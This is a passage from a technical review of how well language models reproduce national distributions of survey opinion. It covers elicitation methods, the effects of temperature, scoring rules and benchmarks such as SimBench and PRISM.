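The figures are weaker evidence about how much values themselves vary, because an alignment score measures distance from the model's answer but not direction. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6, although they disagree completely. Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint, which may be partly why country explained so little of the variation in its scores.

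The result also depends on which questions count as measuring values. For most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about basic values than on the full set, which includes opinions on subjects such as climate change and gay rights. A country's modal answer may therefore be more informative about its politics than about its people's basic values.

### Errors that cancel out in the national figure

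In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model that swapped two groups' answers still matched an evenly split country. The same errors can hide in a country that has a modal answer, such as one with two groups of equal size, where the first splits 80/20 between A and B and the second splits 30/70:

| | First group | Second group | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80/20 | 30/70 | 55/45 |
| Model that swaps the groups | 30/70 | 80/20 | 55/45 |
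| Model that ignores the groups | 55/45 | 55/45 | 55/45 |

Both models have a total variation distance of 0 from the country. The first is 0.50 away from each group and gets both groups' modal answers wrong. The second is 0.25 away from each group and gets the second group's modal answer wrong.

A national test can detect the swap if the groups differ in size, but the difference it measures is small. If the first group makes up 60 percent of the country, the true national split of answers is 60/40 and the swapped one is 50/50. The national distance is then 0.10, a fifth of the error in each group.

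The remedy is to report distances for groups as well as for the country, though estimates for small groups are imprecise. In a national sample of 1,200, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has about 60 respondents, and the margin of error on a question that splits them evenly is about 13 percentage points.

Averages hid a group's losses in real data too. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate responses from 21 models, then simulated letting 100 participants choose one model for everyone in the American sample. The model chosen by 100 white participants seemed to suit the sample as a whole better than the one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it left non-white participants worse off.

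### From opinions to preferences between responses

Opinion surveys are an indirect reference for a feedback judge, because the judge compares responses. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong might still prefer a response that sets out both sides. Zhang and colleagues point out that the surveys contain no questions about language models, and that nobody knows exactly how general attitudes translate into preferences between responses. PRISM offers some evidence that the relationship is weak. Its participants said in advance how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation.

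Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to turn survey answers into synthetic preference data. For each of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries, the model read the person's answers and wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one response that the person should prefer and one that they should not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, and the differences between people within a country remained close to those in the survey. But the respondents never saw the responses, so their preferences are the model's guesses. Each country also had only 100 respondents, so the margin of error on a 55/45 split is about 10 points, which is too wide to identify the modal answer.

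PRISM and Community Alignment asked people directly. PRISM recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform in late 2023. It matched its British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and balanced the samples from other countries by gender where it could. Each participant held up to six conversations on topics of their own choice, some deliberately controversial, and rated the opening responses of up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

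PRISM's participants disagreed a great deal. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the first choice only 45 percent of the time when it was shown. Participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. However, they wrote their own prompts, so several people rarely judged the same responses, and PRISM can't supply a distribution of judgments for a particular comparison.

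The work on Community Alignment began with a separate national survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each sample representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or for help talking to their mother, and chose among four responses. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3. The other three expressed different values, with one at each end of a dimension and one in between.

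Americans chose the default response 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, French people 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. A judge that always favoured the default would therefore disagree with 39 percent of Americans' choices and 65 percent of Indians'. When people chose other responses, their choices varied widely within each country on the two dimensions from the values map, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday ones. Their main analysis also excludes all choices of the default, which made up more than half of choices in three of the countries, and the countries clearly differed in how often people chose it.

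About 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, which gives a margin of error of about three points. This is precise enough to test a judge against a 55/45 split. However, the data cover only 60 prompts and leave out the political questions on which national differences may be larger.

The Community Alignment dataset itself is much bigger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, but it is less representative. The final sample differed considerably from the user population the researchers wanted, so they released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, far more overlap than in PRISM, but ten are still too few to settle a close question. If the real split is 55/45, the larger side wins a majority among ten people only about half the time.

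Measured disagreement also depends on which responses people can choose from. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from a model, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model for four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. People who would prefer a traditional response can't say so if they aren't shown one, so a dataset built from independently drawn responses would make a divided country look more united than it is.

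## Getting a distribution of answers out of a model

A survey provides the distribution of human answers, but an evaluator also has to collect one from the model. The collection method can determine whether the model appears to meet the modal standard, the distributional standard or neither.

### Four methods

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cheapest method uses these probabilities directly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

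1. Write the question with its options labelled A, B, C and D, and end the prompt with "Answer:".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each of the four letters as the next token.
3. Divide each probability by their sum, so that the four shares add up to 100 percent.

One call to the model gives a whole distribution with no sampling error. But the provider has to reveal the probabilities, and OpenAI, for example, reveals only those of the 20 most likely tokens. The method also assumes that the first token is the answer. A model that would normally begin with "My answer is" may put very little probability on any of the letters, and the third step hides this by scaling up whatever probability they have.

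The second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model replies with a single letter, this estimates the same probabilities as the first method, but it takes many more calls and adds some sampling error. Unlike the first method, it also works when the model replies in ordinary sentences, which a person or another model then sorts into the options. On the inequality question, a model that answered in exactly the country's proportions would still be at an average total variation distance of about 0.11 from the country after 30 answers, and about 0.06 after 100.

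An evaluator can instead simulate respondents, describing a different person in each call (perhaps by age, sex, education, income and party) and adding up the answers. This needs at least one call per person and question, as well as data on the mix of people in the country. It assumes the model's answers vary as much as real people's do. Two people with the same age, education and party often disagree, so repeated calls with one description should sometimes give different answers.

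The last method is to ask the model what percentage of people in the country would choose each option. This takes one call and works with any chatbot. It assumes that the model can report the shares accurately, and it doesn't measure how the model itself would answer the question.

Some researchers use hybrid methods. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested having a model write a sequence of 30 answers in one response. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then had another model label each imagined answer as for or against. They avoided direct questions because models tend to agree too readily with whatever position a question mentions. Their results were still unstable, since varying the prompt changed a model's shares for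 and against more than resampling survey respondents changed a country's.

### One model, several results

Take a model whose token probabilities on the inequality question match the country's 55/20/15/10 split exactly. What an evaluator sees when sampling from it depends on a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the software draws an answer:

new share of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all the options)

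At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, and at T = 0 the model always gives that answer, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

| How the evaluator gets the answers | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, or many answers at T = 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
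| Many answers at T = 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 0.26 |
| Many answers at T = 2 | 39% | 24% | 20% | 17% | 0.16 |
| Any number of answers at T = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |

Evaluators often choose T = 0 because it makes results easy to reproduce. But at T = 0, a model whose distribution of answers matches the population's perfectly would give only its most likely answer, so evaluators would report it as purely modal. Keeping only the most frequent of many answers, as Wightman and colleagues did, has nearly the same effect.

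Both the 0 and the 0.45 are correct. The 0 describes the model's probabilities, and the 0.45 describes the answers people would get from a product that runs at T = 0. An evaluator making a claim about a product should therefore use the temperature its users will get.

### The problem with option letters

In 2023, the standard method was to use token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues both did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau.

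All the models favoured the option labelled "A", especially the smaller ones. To remove the effect of order, the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over different orderings of the options. The base models then gave every option nearly equal probability, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more, but not reliably in the right direction. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but only 6 of its 25 answers were nearer to the census than to equal probabilities.

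A model that spreads its answers nearly evenly across the options will seem to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. In an early comparison, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, on the same surveys, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within their categories. The match may therefore be weak evidence of whose opinions the models had learned.

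These models are now old, but the method still does badly on later ones. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using 32 million simulated answers. The models had to predict how real respondents voted in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and how 500 Americans answered seven questions about social change. The researchers also checked whether a model's answers stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 when they stated percentages and 0.74 when the software forced them to pick one valid option.

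Forcing the models to make a single choice predicted individual voters best in all three elections, but the most reliable way to predict the response distributions of groups, such as women or people in one state, was to ask the models for percentages for each described person and average them. Compared with first-token probabilities, this cut the total variation distance by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one, though a few other methods did slightly better in 2025. For the American election, the improvement was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. Having the models reason first didn't consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities, but their evidence comes mainly from votes in two Western countries.

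Much of the recent cross-national work has moved to stated percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used this method for 66 countries and regions because token probabilities are usually too concentrated on one or two options and some models don't provide them. GPT-5 had the best average score in that study, 0.86 out of 1.

Stated percentages have the opposite fault of tending to be too even, which brings back part of the 2023 problem. The same study found that DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia surprisingly well, and suggested that the model had picked up Mongolian views indirectly, perhaps from regional media. In *Speak vs. Know*, the same researchers (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) offered a simpler explanation. Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions for OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages, although the model's training data contained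 almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia's answers are nearly uniform, so percentages that are too even match them well. An evaluator can catch this by also scoring a model that picks options at random. If the random model does about as well, the match is weak evidence that the real model's answers reflect any knowledge of the country.

### Three different questions

An evaluator also has to decide what to ask. Many studies treat these three questions as if they were interchangeable:

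- What do you think about this?
- What would a person from Kenya say?
- How would Kenyans' answers divide?

The first question measures the model's default answers. The second can reasonably be answered in two ways, which matters for the choice of standard. If a model has to guess the answer of one unnamed Kenyan, Kenya's modal answer is the guess most likely to be right, so a model with perfect knowledge of Kenya could justifiably give it every time. The model could just as defensibly treat the question as a role to play and vary its answers in proportion to how common they are among Kenyans. Only the third question is clearly a request for a distribution. Daryani and colleagues used it in their study of how well models track change.

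*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026) shows how much the wording matters. It put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in the languages of thirteen national samples, including those of Egypt, Kenya, India and Mexico. One version of each prompt mentioned no country. For Kenya, the others began with "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

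The scores work like Wu and Bodhwani's Δ, with the model's answer to the plain English question as the default, so a positive score means the prompt helped.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
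| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts that named a country worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, asking for a prediction worked better than role-play in all thirteen samples. Gemini's score is less reliable than the others because the model gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.

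The improvements are small. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average, which means much of that movement didn't bring them closer to the country's answers. The models did best where a country differs sharply from their default answers, especially on religion, and worst on trust in institutions. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prediction prompt moved Qwen's answers slightly further from the human ones.

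The study compares each model's answer with a full distribution, which a single answer can't match when a country is divided. The prompts require the model to choose one option, and the total of 21,008 responses works out to one for each combination of question, sample, prompt and model. For ordered options, the study uses a Wasserstein distance scaled from 0 to 1, and the country's median has the smallest distance of any single answer. In the polarised country described earlier, where 46 percent strongly disagree and 40 percent strongly agree, even the median has a distance of 0.45.

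GPT-5.4's remaining 0.270 is therefore partly error and partly the unavoidable distance between a single answer and the spread of public opinion. The results are good evidence about which wording moves a model's answer towards the middle of a country's opinion. They can't show whether the model can predict how opinion is distributed within the country, because it was never asked for a distribution. Every prompt also ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which is confusing when the model is supposed to predict someone else's view.

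### Emulating people and estimating shares

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026) separates two tasks that correspond roughly to the second and third questions. In emulation, the model answers as one participant at a time and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states the share of participants who would give each answer. The study tested three base models and their post-trained versions on both tasks.

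The test used 59 questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. The models had to match the public as a whole and six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options, and a language model sorted the answers into the options afterwards. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models received an instruction to simulate a participant. The figures are average total variation distances from the human answers:

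| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271. All three post-trained models did much worse when they emulated people, even though the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models did clearly better, but they barely beat equal shares on this measure. On the Wasserstein distance, they beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

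Estimation reversed the order for two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the best result, 0.142.

Part of the gap in emulation could come from the different prompts or from the model that sorted the answers, which agreed with a human annotator 74 percent of the time. But the base models also did better in a separate check using token probabilities, at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It is less certain whether the pattern holds elsewhere, because the questions cover one subject in one country and the companies behind the most capable models don't release the base versions. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

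### Knowing a distribution and acting on it

The post-trained Olmo 3 32B's answer distribution is at a distance of 0.185 from Americans' when the model states what share of them gives each answer, and 0.427 when it answers as an American. Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. "Knowledge" here means only that the model can state the distribution fairly accurately.

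In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this gap most closely, mainly with GPT-4o. When they told the model to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. The test shows that the model failed to follow the distribution, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the distribution, since the numbers were in the prompt.

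Their more informative survey test used 100 Pew questions with five ordered answers and 100 simulated Americans. When they put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, 57 percent of the person-question pairs they checked gave an identical answer every time. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking the model for the percentages directly reduced this to 0.22 and took one call per question instead of 100. Basing the simulated people on actual Pew respondents didn't help, so a poor choice of people doesn't explain the failure. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, they beat simulation by 0.34 to 0.49.

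Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of the artificial tests, the model preferred its top answer so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions helped more but still left a distance of 0.36.

Simulated respondents still do badly with models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave eight questions to 640 simulated people running on GPT-6-sol. The share choosing a given option was off by about 31 percentage points on average, and most changes to the set-up left the error between 29 and 32. These errors are weaker evidence of a gap between what a model knows about a population and how it answers when simulating its members, because a model that was wrong about the population would also produce errors like these.

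Liu and colleagues tested the gap across countries. They asked three open-weight models to answer WVS questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and separately to state the percentage giving each answer. They measured the spread of answers with entropy, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all options are equally common). The human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

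The two methods were about equally good at finding a country's most common answer, or one close to it on the scale. Stated percentages did better almost entirely because they matched the spread of answers more closely. The choice of method may therefore matter little on average under the modal standard, but it can decide the result under the distributional standard.

On 37 percent of individual questions, though, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability. A model might thus state that a country divides 55/20/15/10 among options A to D, but choose B every time when told to answer as someone from that country. Even if the stated percentages were accurate, the model's answers would match neither the country's most common answer nor its distribution of answers.

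Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions:

blend = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

The weight w is chosen so that the blend keeps the model's actual top answer while staying close to the stated percentages. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the blend's top answer matched the model's 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for stated percentages alone, but the total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The blend may give a fairer single score, but it doesn't change the model, so users would still get the same answers. Reporting the two distributions separately gives readers more information.

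A developer who wants the model's answers to vary in the right proportions can't just tell it to choose at random. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. The developer could instead have the model state the percentages and let ordinary software draw an answer with those odds. The answers would then match the country's as closely as the stated percentages do, which can be checked only against survey data. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examined six cases in which a model's answer probabilities were used as estimates of population shares. Some were accurate, but three were off by 13, 16 and 24 percentage points.

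## Testing a model against both standards

An evaluator who has the response distributions of a country and a model must still choose a score for comparing them. A model can maximize many common scores by giving the same answer every time. A high score may therefore mean that the model reproduces the country's division of opinion, or only that it repeats a single high-scoring answer.

### What each score rewards

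Accuracy measures how many individual people's answers the model matches. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that go to it, then

expected accuracy = sum of pᵢqᵢ over all the options

A model's expected rate of matching individuals is an average of the country's answer shares, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, so it can't exceed the largest share. A model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer. In the country that splits 55/20/15/10 on inequality, always answering A matches 55 percent of people, while reproducing the split matches only 37.5 percent. The majority choice rate, which measures how often a fine-tuned model gives the majority's answer, also rewards always giving the most common answer, as do tests that let a model replace human annotators if it agrees with them often enough.

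On an ordered scale, evaluators often measure how far the model's answer lies from each person's. Absolute error rewards the median. Raising the answer by one step brings it closer to everyone above it and takes it further from everyone else, so the move pays off only while more than half the people are above. Squared error counts large misses more heavily and rewards the mean. Take the polarised country described earlier, where 46 percent answer 1, 40 percent answer 5 and few people are in between:

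| Model's answer | People matched | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (the mode) | 46% | 1.87 | 7.03 |
| Always 2 (the median) | 6% | 1.79 | 4.29 |
| Always 3 (nearest to the mean) | 3% | 1.83 | 3.55 |
| In the country's proportions | 38% | 1.97 | 7.07 |

Each fixed answer scores best in one column, while the proportional model scores best in none and has the largest error of the four on both measures. The alignment score that Wightman and colleagues gave each European respondent is a form of absolute error, so it also favours models whose answers are near the median.

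The log score rewards the true distribution. For each person, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to that person's answer and takes the negative logarithm as a penalty. The average penalty is

entropy of the people's answers + Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the people

The model can't change the entropy. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only matching the country gives the lowest average penalty. On the inequality question, with natural logarithms, the average penalty is 1.17 for the proportional model and 1.39 for equal shares. A model that puts 97 percent on A and 1 percent on each other option gets 2.09. A model that gives A all the probability gets an infinite penalty, because it assigns zero probability to answers that 45 percent of people chose. The infinite penalty is a problem when the evaluator estimates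 probabilities by counting answers, since an option that never came up in 100 tries may still have a small probability. Adding a small amount to every count avoids this.

Total variation distance also rewards the true distribution, but only if the evaluator first pools people's answers. If the evaluator instead compares the model's shares with each person's single answer and averages the distances, the result is exactly 1 minus the expected accuracy. That average rewards the mode, even though it uses a distributional measure.

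*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that gave standard surveys to language models. Five used accuracy, five used squared or absolute differences, and four used a distance between whole distributions. The rest used a correlation or an index, or made no such comparison.

The pass mark for any score has to allow for chance. Two random surveys of 1,000 people from the same country would typically be about 0.03 apart in total variation distance on the inequality question, so a model at that distance from a survey matches the country about as well as a second survey would. For the modal standard, an evaluator can exclude questions where the top two answers are too close to tell which is more common, then report how often the model gives the modal answer on the rest.

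### Sharpening the human answers

A model that is far from a country's distribution may have collapsed onto the modal answer, or it may simply be wrong about the country. To tell these apart, an evaluator can build an exaggerated version of the country and see which version the model fits better:

1. Raise each option's share to the fourth power.
2. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 100 percent again.
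3. Measure the model's distance from the original shares and from the sharpened ones.

The calculation is the same as lowering a model's temperature to 0.25, except that it applies to the people. The inequality country's 55/20/15/10 becomes 97.6/1.7/0.5/0.1. Four models show what the test can and can't detect:

| Model's answers (A/B/C/D) | Distance from original | Distance from sharpened |
|---|---|---|
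| 60/18/13/9 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 90/5/3/2 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Always B | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The test shows that the second model has collapsed onto the mode. The last model has also collapsed, but onto the wrong answer, and the test measures it as closer to the original. An evaluator who looked only at which distance was smaller would miss this collapse, so the test also needs to check the entropy of the model's answers.

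It also works only where people disagree, because if 95 percent of a country gives one answer, the original and sharpened versions are almost identical. And the fourth power is too weak for a near-tie. In the polarised country, it turns 46 and 40 percent into about 64 and 36, which still looks divided. An evaluator can instead search for the power that brings the country's distribution closest to the model's. A result of 1 means the model's spread is right, a higher number means the model is too concentrated on popular answers, and a lower number means it is too even. For the model that answers 90/5/3/2, the best power is about 2.7.

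Santurkar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, and they wanted to know whether it was unrepresentative or was reproducing the most common view of some group. They sharpened the answer distributions of American political groups with a temperature of 0.001, which is equivalent to raising each answer's share to the thousandth power and rescaling. This leaves essentially one answer unless there is an exact tie. They then compared nine models with both the original and sharpened distributions on contentious topics. Only text-davinci-003 stood out, and its answers seemed to converge on the modal views of liberals and moderates. They point out that someone who looked only at modes would have called the model highly representative of Democrats.

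They report that the result didn't depend much on the temperature they chose. But the result covers only one old model in one country, and it relies on the probabilities of option letters, which later work found unreliable. It therefore supports the usefulness of the test more strongly than the claim that current models collapse in the same way.

### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the broadest distributional test so far, combines 20 existing datasets into one benchmark. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Latin America and Europe, along with moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. People from more than 130 countries took part, though only eight of the datasets used representative sampling and all the prompts are in English. For each question, the model has to predict how a described group's answers are distributed.

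The score compares the model with a guess of equal shares:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the people / equal shares' distance from the people)

The distances are total variation distances. A perfect match scores 100 and equal shares score 0. On the inequality question, equal shares have a distance of 0.30 and a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.45, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.45/0.30) = −50. The same model scores 64 on a question where 80 percent of people choose A and the rest divide evenly among the other answers.

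Of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a score of 40.80, which means it removed about two-fifths of the error that a guess of equal shares would make. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Bigger models generally did better, but more reasoning when answering barely helped. The models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes. On questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, even the leading models often did worse than a guess of equal shares.

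Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, using Liu and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale, and calculated how much post-training changed the score. Where people agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and improvement was −0.942, but this is for averages over groups of questions, and individual questions would scatter more.

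The inequality question has an entropy of 0.84, just above the level where post-training stops helping. The World Values Survey questions that Liu and colleagues used averaged 0.77, just below that level. Many questions about national values therefore fall in the range where post-training has a small average effect and could help or hurt on any given question.

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to separate the effect post-training has through the entropy, or spread, of the model's answers from the rest of its effect. Post-training made the answers less spread out, which lowered the score by 1.74 points. Its other effects added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better. The net effect was an average gain of 4.72 points.

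This separation is useful, but two features of the design make the conclusion less secure. First, the benchmark uses token probabilities as base models' answers but percentages stated in text as post-trained models' answers, so each comparison changes the method as well as the training. Some of the 6.46 points may come from the better method. Second, the scoring divides by the average distance for the whole dataset instead of the distance for each question, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly. As a result, a model that gives every option an equal share scores above 0 on divided questions and below 0 on questions with near-consensus. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' probabilities are often nearly equal whatever the question, so base models could gain on divided questions even if they contain no information about how opinion divides.

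The benchmark has a second set of questions, chosen because demographic groups answer them very differently. All five leading models were worse at predicting a specific group's answers than the general population's answers to the same question. The loss averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, compared with 1.2 for men and women.

SimBench's leading models date from early 2025, and results for newer models come from other tests. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested models on 15 social science studies held out of training. The normalised error in response distributions was 0.125 to 0.164 for general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It was 0.076 for Chiron, a specialised model, though Chiron was trained on 63 other studies from the same collection. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy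 Attitudes* (2026) found only a small gain between generations. GPT-5 variants averaged 59.9 on its 30 tests, compared with 57.0 for GPT-4.1 variants, and smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family. These figures can't be converted into SimBench scores, but they make it unwise to assume that newer general-purpose models have solved the problem.

### Cultural consensus theory

Distances between distributions treat each question separately. Cultural consensus theory starts from the people and asks how far they share one pattern of answers. The theory comes from cultural anthropology, where Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in 1986 as a way to estimate what a group believes when the researcher has no answer key. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply it to language models as follows:

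1. Put the answers in a table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
2. Correlate each respondent's answers with every other respondent's. The result is a matrix of agreement between people.
3. Find the matrix's first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of the agreement as possible.
4. Calculate the variance explained, λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ), where the λs are the matrix's eigenvalues in descending order. It is high when one pattern accounts for most of the agreement.
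5. Give each respondent a competence score between 0 and 1, based on how strongly that person's answers relate to the first factor.
6. Estimate the group's consensus answer to each question as the average answer, weighted by competence.

They do this once for people and once for models, then compare the results in two ways. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding. The difference in variance explained is the models' figure minus the people's, so a positive number means the models agree with one another more than the people do. Together, the measures can show whether models give a country's typical answer and whether they overstate how widely people share it.

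The "competence" score is misleadingly named, because it measures conformity to the consensus. Real people depart from that consensus, so a model that always gave the typical answer would outscore most of them. In several subjects, some models scored higher than the average human respondent. As Pothugunta and Lalor note, this doesn't mean that the models know the culture better than its members.

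The study covers ten countries and uses 146 WVS questions on 12 subjects. Five of the countries have low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany), and five have high diversity (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered each question under six prompts. Most of the prompts asked how someone from the country would answer.

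| Subject | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Low diversity | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Corruption | High diversity | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| Religious values | Low diversity | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Religious values | High diversity | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| Happiness and well-being | Low diversity | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Happiness and well-being | High diversity | 0.44 | −0.03 |

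On corruption and religion, the models' consensus answer was usually the same as the people's, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. This pattern is expected from models that meet something like the modal standard but fail the distributional one.

The happiness result is the reverse, at least in the less diverse countries, where people shared a pattern that the models didn't. However, the sample questions for this subject are about hardship, such as whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or shelter in the past year. They measure living conditions more than values, so the result is weak evidence about how well models capture what makes people in Japan or Greece happy. Happiness was also the only subject in which the difference in variance explained varied significantly between the two groups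 of countries after a correction for multiple tests.

These results can't show that any single model's answers have lost their spread. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each of the 60 rows of model data contains one model's fixed answers under one prompt. The rows differ only because the models and prompt wordings differ. If all ten models reproduced a country's distribution of answers perfectly when sampled, but each gave the modal answer at temperature 0, they would agree completely, and the study would record strong consensus inflation. To test one model's spread, an evaluator would need to sample many sets of answers from it and treat each set as a respondent.

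The consensus answer is a rounded average, so it can also differ from the modal answer. The scoring makes this worse by ignoring whether a person's answers follow the main pattern or run exactly against it. Suppose half a country answers 1, 5, 1, 5 to four questions and the other half answers 5, 1, 5, 1. The first factor then explains all the variance and everyone gets full competence, so the method reports perfect consensus on an answer of 3 to every question, although nobody answered 3. Real survey data are unlikely to be so extreme, but an evaluator should check that respondents' scores on the first factor all have the same sign before treating a high figure as agreement.

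### When the answers don't fit together

A model can match a country's distribution of answers on every question and still misrepresent which answers people hold together. Suppose half the population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that answers each question independently, with an even chance of yes or no, has a total variation distance of 0 on both. But half of its simulated people answer yes to one question and no to the other, which nobody in the country does. A developer would create this problem by having a model state percentages for each question and using software to draw each answer separately.

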